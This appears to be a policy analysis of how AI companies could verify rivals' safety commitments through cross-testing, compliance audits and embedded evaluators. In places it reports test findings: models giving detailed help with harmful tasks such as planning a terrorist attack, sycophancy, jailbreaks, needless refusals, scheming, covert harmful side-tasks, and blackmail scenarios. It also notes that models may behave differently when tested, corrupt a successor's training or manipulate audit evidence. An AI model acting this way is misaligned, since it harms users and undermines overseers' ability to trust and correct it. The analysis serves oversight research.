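Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company accessed the other's models through the public API, the interface for software developers, and each relaxed some of the usual filters on its own models. Both mainly wanted to learn what the models would try to do, not how likely they were to cause harm in practice.

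Anthropic's largest test used a version of Claude to play users and invent difficult situations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model was being tested. The misuse scores were averaged over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI used its existing tests of jailbreaks, factual errors, conflicting instructions and scheming (pursuing hidden aims by deception).

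| Subject | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users | Anthropic | Every model except o3 had some difficulty |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 scored high in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models generally did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
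| Users' requests that conflict with the developer's instructions | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Factual questions without web browsing | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more errors |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic's testers found that none of the Anthropic or OpenAI models they tested was "egregiously misaligned", but all of them behaved worryingly in some simulations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful tasks, such as planning a terrorist attack, sometimes after only a direct request.

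Anthropic and OpenAI each published results that favoured the other. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude was better at following the developer's instructions. This is evidence that rivals can review each other candidly, but neither company had to delay a model or change its safeguards because of what it found, so neither faced the conflict of interest that a competitor clause would create.

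The right of reply was more realistic. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, and the reports contain several technical problems that a rival might catch. Anthropic's software passed instructions for using tools as ordinary text instead of through OpenAI's dedicated system, which almost certainly caused the clear tool errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6 per cent of conversations. After allowing for mistakes by its automatic grader, OpenAI found that Claude did about as well as o3 on one jailbreak test.

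Mistakes like Anthropic's can make a dangerous model look safe. In one test, a model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to software that handled OpenAI's models poorly. A competitor relying on such a test could wrongly conclude that a rival's model had not crossed a capability threshold.

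The choice of tests can also favour the rival whose models are being tested. OpenAI's conflicting instructions came from people who had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. A company's in-house tests are likely to be best at finding problems it already knows about in its own models. Both companies warned against exact comparisons for reasons like these.

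The exercise's more basic limitation for verification is that it didn't test commitments. Relaxing the filters was the right way to study the models themselves, but it left out the classifiers that Anthropic runs outside the model to prevent help with biological weapons. Neither company examined the other's weight security, internal use or unreleased systems. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results appeared, so they didn't cover its newest model.

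The joint tests by Anthropic and OpenAI depended on continued goodwill. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use. Anthropic told Wired that August that OpenAI could still use its models for benchmarking and safety tests, so the dispute did not necessarily rule out another round of tests. But a competitor that can withdraw access at will can end a review when the results begin to matter.

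Anthropic expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. It preferred to release its tests for others to use. In October 2025 it published Petri, an open-source auditing tool that lets any developer examine a rival's public models without arranging a joint exercise. OpenAI wanted more standard testing software and thought that government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could help provide it.

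### What rivals tell each other directly

Outside tests can't check most of what a competitor clause depends on, so a rival has to provide the remaining information. Companies already have a channel for sharing some safety information. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, they promised to create or join a forum for sharing safety standards, as well as information about new dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that July, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

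In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a new jailbreak, for example, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them. The members at the time did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so even if members shared everything, some possible counterparties would have been left out.

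This kind of sharing works because the members face the same attackers. They have less reason to share evidence about their own adherence, since a company that admits it has missed a safeguard may free a competitor from a promise to delay. A forum can therefore be very good at circulating warnings without ever establishing whether its members keep their commitments.

Companies can share information with a single rival, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their test results, or publish it, as OpenAI did with its perplexity figures. In both cases, each company chooses what its rivals see.

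### Competition law, trade secrets and security

The main rules restricting agreements that reduce competition are section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Warning a rival about a jailbreak carries little legal risk. Telling it when a model will launch or how much computing capacity is available is riskier, because companies can use such facts to coordinate their plans. An agreement to postpone a model is riskier still, since it directly limits what customers can buy.

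A safety motive doesn't necessarily make an agreement between competitors lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down because competition makes them careless would be making a similar argument, though a court might see a narrow agreement about testing differently.

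In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding with Daimler, in technical meetings, to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. A shared minimum safety standard that each AI company is free to exceed is therefore easier to defend than an understanding that nobody will exceed it.

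Technical review can also expose trade secrets, which the law protects only while their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A confidentiality agreement can preserve that protection, but a rival's engineers can't forget a training method after seeing it. If they later build something similar, the two companies may end up in court over where the idea came from. In the White House commitments, companies agreed to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to people whose jobs require it, which would normally exclude a competitor's safety team.

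Even companies that trust each other have a security reason for secrecy, because the best evidence of a safeguard's strength is often what an attacker would most like to have. A detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief, and sharing it creates a second place to steal it from. A list of jailbreaks that still work is dangerous for the same reason.

### An intermediary that reports only a conclusion

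Many of these difficulties arise because A wants to see B's evidence when it only needs to know whether B has kept its commitment. B could show the evidence to an independent assessor, who would tell A whether B met criteria that A and B had agreed on in advance. A might learn only that B met the criteria on 1 March.

Using an intermediary reduces the competition-law risk because a developer doesn't see its rival's launch dates or computing plans. But an intermediary alone doesn't make an exchange lawful. US competition authorities once offered a "safety zone" for surveys run by a third party, which was written for health care but widely used elsewhere. The data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine at least five companies' data, with none contributing more than a quarter. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023. A competitor clause would have fitted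 the guidance badly anyway, because such a clause depends on current information about a handful of companies. An intermediary also can't make an unlawful agreement to delay lawful, because it changes only what the companies know about each other.

The wording of a question also affects how much the answer reveals. If A asks whether B will soon have a highly capable model, even a bare "yes" reveals something about B's plans. Anthropic's strongest matching clause depends only on whether every relevant competitor can make a strong argument for its safety, so an assessor could give one answer for the whole group. If there were several competitors, a "no" would not reveal which one had failed. Repeated questions would gradually undo this protection, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The companies should therefore also agree on how often anyone can ask.

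Using an outside assessor protects trade secrets better than review by a competitor's engineers, because the developer under review has to trust only one party, which has a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's procedure for outside review of its risk reports shows how this could work. Reviewers see nearly everything, including what Anthropic has removed from the public version, and publish their disagreements without revealing confidential details. They also judge whether the removed material affects those disagreements. A rival could learn from such a review that the confidential material mattered without seeing it.

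The same arrangement reduces the security risk if the assessor examines sensitive evidence on B's premises and takes no copies. For instance, the assessor could check whether B's protections for its model weights meet an agreed standard without describing those protections to A.

In exchange, A gives up the chance to check the reasoning for itself. A bare "yes" could come from a careless inspection or from an assessor who depends on B for business. The assessor should therefore also disclose how it conducted the review, including what kinds of evidence it examined, what it requested but did not receive, and who paid it. None of this would reveal B's methods, and it would let A distinguish an honest inspection from a certificate issued without one.

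## Third-party audits and embedded assessors

An outside assessor can check whether a company follows its safety framework (adherence) or whether following it would keep risk acceptably low (adequacy). The wording of a competitor clause determines which check it needs.

A company that has found a matching promise in a rival's framework still needs an audit of adherence to check whether the rival keeps it. Anthropic's strongest matching clause calls for a review of adequacy, because the clause requires a strong safety argument and a company could fully follow a weak framework without being able to make one. For OpenAI's relaxation clause, an assessor would mainly need to inspect a rival's safeguards on a dangerous model and compare them with OpenAI's, regardless of what the rival had promised in its framework.

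Auditors can more easily check whether a company keeps its safety commitments than whether those commitments are adequate, because the company has already written the standard it must meet. Yet most of the outside assessments that AI companies agreed to in late 2026 examine how models behave, which helps in judging whether the commitments are adequate but doesn't establish whether the companies keep them.

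### How a compliance review would work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out a detailed plan for auditing whether companies follow their safety frameworks. It lists rival developers among those who would benefit, partly because some companies already define acceptable risk by what their competitors have released.

No existing type of firm has all the skills needed to review an AI developer's compliance. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of keeping clients' secrets, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues published their paper. The paper therefore suggests that an accounting firm lead the review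 and hire an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor. However, when several firms share the work, it can be unclear which of them is responsible for a mistake.

The paper sorts the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers. To see what each tier adds, suppose company B has promised that its safety team will approve every new model before employees start using it.

- **Structural evidence**, such as organisation charts and board minutes, can show that B has a safety team with this power.
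- **Procedural evidence**, such as internal reports and approval emails, can show that the team approved a particular model on 10 May.
- **Operational evidence**, such as staff interviews, can reveal that some engineers were already using the model in April.
- **Technical evidence**, such as system logs, can establish the date on which they started.

A reviewer limited to the first two tiers would probably conclude that B had kept its promise. The deeper tiers hold the evidence most likely to reveal a breach, but they also cost more and expose more secrets, so a company has legitimate reasons to withhold that evidence.

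The reviewer also needs a way to turn a broad promise into something it can check. For more thorough reviews, Homewood and colleagues favour a list of controls, which are specific processes or technical measures that are either in place or not. In their example, the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, and the controls include naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

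A company could pass all these checks with a safety case that was wrong, because the checks establish only that people are looking for errors. The company, or a firm it hires, would also write the list of controls before the review, so it could choose ones it already meets. A rival should therefore ask to see the controls as well as the result. Reviewers also normally test only a sample of the controls. If five of a company's 100 controls have failed and a reviewer tests 20 at random, the reviewer has about a one-in-three chance of missing all five.

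Some promises are too vague to test, whatever list of controls a reviewer uses. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify these, which would let a rival tell the promises a company had kept from those nobody could test.

### What can go wrong

Assessors can leak secrets or become targets for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR itself disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An assessor that works for several AI companies would be an attractive target because it could hold secrets from all of them.

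Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or own shares that would lose value if a launch was delayed. Private interviews and whistleblower protections can help, but only if employees believe the company will honour them.

A reviewer that wants to keep a large client has a reason to pass it, especially if it also sells the client other services. It also has a reason to be strict, because a reputation for leniency would leave its passes with little credibility. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that provides no other paid services to the company, including model evaluations. This is hard to reconcile with their wish to involve evaluation organisations, because the ones that know a company's models best have often already worked for it.

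They offer companies three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| **Evidence** | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four tiers |
| **What the public learns** | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
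| **If the company is in breach** | No delay | It delays some actions until it has fixed a few key areas | It delays some actions until it has fixed a broader set of key areas |
| **Timing** | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either of the first two levels in their first review. A minimalist review would be nearly useless to a rival, which would learn only that the review had happened. Even at the comprehensive level, the detailed findings would go to business customers, industry bodies and governments, and other developers would see only the public summary unless an industry body passed on more.

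### Anthropic's two kinds of review

By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised compliance reviews of their frameworks. Anthropic's policy does not require it to publish the result of its annual procedural review, so a rival may never see it. The policy also changes often, so reviewers covering the year to the end of July 2026 would have had to apply six versions, from 2.2 to 3.4.

Anthropic's separate process for outside review of its risk reports is closer to a test of adequacy. The reviewer judges whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether its main claims are right, and recommends ways to reduce the risks further.

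This outside review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a highly capable model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and its public version must omit so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition. A heavily redacted report on a less capable model needs no outside review unless the Trust asks for one.

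The ban on financial interests and close personal ties covers reviewers and their superiors. Anthropic also wants reviewers to have reasons to be candid, such as revenue, reputation and success that do not "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that wording would admit an organisation that got 90 per cent of its income from AI developers, though the Trust could still reject it.

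The rules on redaction are stronger. Anthropic can withhold material from the outside reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. Different reviewers may see different sections, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. The reviewers can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

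A rival may currently get the review of Anthropic's report too late to decide whether to delay its own model alongside Anthropic's. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer may already have approved the report and decided what to do with the model. Anthropic would like reviews to be finished before the board considers a report, and may eventually require this.

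METR has carried out several of these reviews. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, as well as a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In an earlier pilot, METR interviewed key employees too. In both reviews, METR tried to mark the conclusions that drew on non-public evidence, so a rival can tell which conclusions it has to take on trust.

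### The September pledges

A reviewer who works from a company's report depends on what the company chose to include. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The case for embedded assessors is that tests of a finished model come too late and cover too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. A model with harmful goals could also do damage inside the company before its release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Models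 may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

The point about procedures matters most to a rival, because an embedded evaluator might find out whether the company kept its promises to monitor a model during training or delay its internal use.

Anthropic acted on its pledge within about a month. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

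Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Because METR's conclusions can cover practices, it is free to report on whether Anthropic follows its policy, as well as on the models. But Anthropic has not promised a finding on each commitment in the policy.

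Anthropic is developing three levels of access for third-party evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds come closest to matching in this area, so this review is the outside evidence that a rival could most easily compare with its own commitments, but it is subject to Anthropic's approval. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

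These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. METR had publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access.

Even with generous access, a small team can struggle to review all the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts it with the resident teams that examine large banks. Krell's company sells security services, but an earlier investigation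 supports his view. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

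A small team can still audit a few commitments well. Six people could probably establish whether Anthropic had kept its ASL-3 safeguards running for the past three months, though they could not vouch for everything the company does. A competitor clause usually requires only this kind of finding about a specific commitment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI already used outsiders to test its models and had published some of the confidentiality terms it set for them. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments.

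| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring awaits agreement |
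| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models, including during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

The agreements give the assessors some valuable evidence. Apollo will see relevant code, training data and results, and can query versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

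That right matters because Apollo's other terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in a post on the agreements, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. A rival might therefore read that a safeguard works without seeing any of the tests, though Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

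Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, if OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, but it also lets the company keep a true account out of the report when the records are incomplete.

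Transluce published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement forbids it to publish results about such models, so a rival will learn nothing about them from Transluce. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

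### How far the access falls short

Critics argue that OpenAI's agreements do not deliver what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessments are narrow and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

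OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

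The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce writes that its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might begin cautiously, but Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier, despite the same lack. OpenAI may still treat these pilots as a first step, as it says it will.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff may affect what they tell assessors. The company had recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reasons involved inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from speaking to assessors. Homewood and colleagues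 warn about this kind of self-censorship, which could occur even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three.

Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a competitor clause, this is the most important gap. Broader access alone would not close it, because an assessor with all of an employee's privileges could still spend four months studying how models deceive people without checking whether the company had delayed a model when its framework required it to.

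### The White House Accord

Both companies also link their assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described its duty as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls, and presented its four agreements as supporting that duty.

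The accord could help with competitor clauses because it applies the same pledge to several rivals. But an auditor checks a company against a standard, while an evaluator may only test its models. If either is enough, as Anthropic's wording suggests, two signatories can both keep the pledge and produce findings that nobody can compare. For example, one could have an accounting firm audit its adherence while the other hires researchers to study a single training run.

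### What a rival learns

A developer deciding whether to delay a model needs a finding about a particular commitment by its rival before it makes that decision, whereas the public may reasonably want a general sense of whether an AI company is careful.

| Assessment | What a rival can read | What it bears on | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's annual procedural review** | Possibly nothing | Adherence to procedures | When Anthropic changes the policy or its conduct |
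| **Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports** | The review, without confidential details | Mostly adequacy | At the latest with the next report, in three to six months |
| **METR inside Anthropic** | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Risks, incidents and practices | When the models or practices METR examined change |
| **Apollo inside OpenAI** | Two reports, perhaps without the evidence | Safeguards against models that work against their developers | When OpenAI moves beyond the models and periods agreed for the study |
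| **Transluce inside OpenAI** | One report, on released models only | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | When OpenAI changes the tests or releases new models |

The finding may be old by the time it is published. Anthropic's risk reports can describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and a reviewer may take another 30 days to comment, so a rival could be reading about safeguards from two months earlier. An assessment meant for a competitor clause should therefore expire on a fixed date, or earlier if something relevant changes, such as the start of a new training run.

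The wording of a finding also shows how much work the assessor did. Homewood and colleagues note that an audit usually offers more assurance than a review. After an audit that gives "reasonable assurance", accountants state a positive opinion, such as that the company complied with its policy in all important respects. After a review that gives only "limited assurance", they state that nothing came to their attention to suggest that it hadn't complied. The weaker statement can be true even if the assessor looked at very little. Anthropic's policy does not specify which level of assurance its annual procedural review must provide, so a rival that sees the result should check.

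### Who pays and who chooses

A rival will also want to know who paid the assessor. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, which is covering only the computing, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it should be able to survive without any one company's fees. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

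An assessor that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and either could decline to renew the arrangement after a damaging report. Each company also chose its own assessors. A rival would have more reason to trust the findings if it had a say in the choice, as in commercial arbitration, where each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. The companies could also pay into a common fund and appoint the assessor for a fixed term, so that it would lose nothing by giving one of them a failing assessment.

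METR has already applied a common assessment to several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The developers also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer and then a public one covering them all. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases.

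METR's exercise solves two problems that separate agreements leave open, because the same assessor examines the rivals at about the same time and can repeat the comparison before it goes out of date. But each participant approved which of its private information METR could disclose, so a rival could not be sure that the public report included the facts most relevant to its own decision. The exercise also assessed risk, not whether developers had kept their promises. To serve a competitor clause, METR would have to add a finding on whether each developer had kept the commitments its rivals were relying on, and the developers would have to agree beforehand that they could not withhold it.

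## How much evidence is enough

Anthropic's duties under its competitor clauses begin when it has "strong evidence" or "clear evidence" about its rivals. Anthropic also writes in its policy that these commitments are for situations in which it "can be confident" that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. It attaches no number to any of these phrases. One reader could take "strong" to mean 60 per cent confidence and another 99, and a rival hoping to trigger the clause wouldn't know how much proof to supply.

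How sure a developer should be that a rival has made a matching commitment depends on what it would lose by being wrong. If it wrongly concludes that the rival is committed (a false match), it holds back alone. If it fails to recognize a real commitment (a missed match), it presses ahead even though the rival was ready to wait.

### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the probability that company B has a matching commitment. Let L₁ be company A's loss from a false match and L₂ its loss from a missed one. If A treats B as committed, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L₁. If A treats B as uncommitted, its expected loss is *p* × L₂. Treating B as committed is at least as good when

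(1 − *p*) × L₁ ≤ *p* × L₂, or equivalently *p* ≥ L₁ / (L₁ + L₂).

How sure A needs to be depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If a false match is three times as bad as a missed one, A should treat B as committed once A is 75 per cent sure. If a missed match is three times as bad as a false one, 25 per cent is enough. In the opening section's two-company game, the threshold was two thirds because A lost 2 points by holding back alone and 1 point by pressing on against a company that held back.

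Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument that holding back alone can be harmful would defend the ratio of 3 to 1, as would a company that expected to lose customers permanently during a long delay. People who think the race itself is the main danger would favor the opposite ratio. In their view, a few weeks' unnecessary delay would do little harm, but the chance for every leading company to slow down may not come again if it is missed.

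A company and the public can also count different losses. The company pays for much of a false match in lost revenue, while the public bears most of the danger from a missed one. If the company counts a false match as three times as bad as a missed one, and the public counts a missed match as three times as bad as a false one, they will disagree about what A should do whenever *p* is between 25 and 75 per cent, even if they agree about the evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, A gains from a missed match, so it has no self-interested reason to wait, whatever the evidence about B.

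The same standard of proof can favour opposite errors, depending on what the developer has to prove. Suppose "strong evidence" means 90 per cent certainty. Anthropic must then be 90 per cent sure that its rivals are careful before its matching clause binds it, which makes sense if a false match is nine times as bad as a missed one. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival *lacks* comparable safeguards before relaxing its own. If that also requires 90 per cent certainty, OpenAI must keep treating the rival as careful until the chance that it is careful falls to 10 per cent, which makes sense if a missed match is nine times as bad as a false one.

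Nobody can measure these losses precisely. In *The politics of verification* (1985), a book on arms control from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Allan Krass makes a similar objection to formulas for deciding when verification is good enough. He argues that analysts can sometimes estimate an agreement's risks but have virtually no way to quantify most of its benefits. The rule is still useful for separating disagreements about B, the only kind that more auditing can settle, from disagreements about how much harm an error would do.

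### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose A initially thinks B is as likely as not to intend to keep its commitment. An auditor then checks whether B is keeping it. Companies that intend to keep their commitments pass this audit 90 per cent of the time, and the others pass 20 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the error rates of such audits.

Out of 200 companies like B, 100 would have genuine commitments, and 90 of those companies would pass. The other 100 would have hollow commitments, and 20 of those companies would pass. So 90 of the 110 companies that passed would be genuine, and A should now be about 82 per cent sure that B's commitment is genuine. That is enough if A requires 75 per cent confidence, but not if it requires 90 per cent.

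The result depends heavily on what A believed beforehand.

| A's confidence before the audit | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 95% | 33% |

A pass is 4.5 times as likely from a genuine commitment as from a hollow one, so it multiplies the odds that B's commitment is genuine by 4.5. If the odds started even, two passes from fully independent audits would raise them to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

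A second audit of the same documents adds much less. If misleading approval emails fooled the first auditor, they will probably fool the next one too. Suppose a hollow commitment that passed the first audit will pass the second 80 per cent of the time, and a genuine one 95 per cent of the time. The second pass multiplies the odds that the commitment is genuine by only about 1.2, and A's confidence rises from 82 to 84 per cent. A would learn more from an auditor who examined the system logs instead of the emails.

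The negotiators of START, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, deliberately made some of its verification measures overlap so that neither side had to depend on a single source of information (Thielmann, 2010, *New START Verification*). For example, inspectors counted warheads at missile bases, and each side also received recordings of the data that the other's missiles transmitted in test flights.

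Two auditors who use the same AI model to read a company's logs could both miss whatever the model hides, a weakness that missile inspections did not have. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case.

The 20 per cent figure also depends on how good A thinks a dishonest rival would be at deception. If A believes the rival would stage the whole inspection, so that hollow commitments would pass as often as genuine ones, A learns nothing from a pass. SIPRI gives an extreme case from the late 1950s, when American politicians accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get far ahead in long-range missiles. John Kennedy and Maxwell Taylor took the lack of evidence for a large Soviet deployment as a sign that one was imminent. Criteria fixed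 in advance would guard against this kind of reasoning too.

### When every competitor has to comply

Anthropic's strongest matching clause requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. If there are five, and A is 90 per cent sure that each is committed, the chance that all five are committed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, assuming they are independent. To be 95 per cent sure of all five, A would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each. Even a 25 per cent threshold for the group would require about 76 per cent for each.

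The next table starts from even odds for each rival, uses the same audit, and assumes that the audits are independent and all come back clean.

| Clean audits of each rival | Confidence in each | Confidence in both of two rivals | Confidence in all of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| Two | 95% | 91% | 79% |
| Three | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Becoming 95 per cent sure of five rivals would therefore take fifteen clean audits. A clause that covers "all competitors" makes missed matches much more likely than its wording suggests, because small doubts about several companies add up quickly, and a reader who thinks of "strong evidence" about one company may not notice this.

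The rivals may not act independently, which can raise confidence that all of them are complying. If one law bound all five companies and they always kept or broke their promises together, 90 per cent confidence in each would also be 90 per cent confidence in the group. Competition could have a similar effect, since each company might keep its promise only while the others did.

A condition that covers fewer companies is easier to satisfy. Anthropic already counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will. If that leaves two companies, 90 per cent confidence in each gives 81 per cent confidence in both, and A can concentrate its auditing on them. But A has to keep checking whether any other company has caught up.

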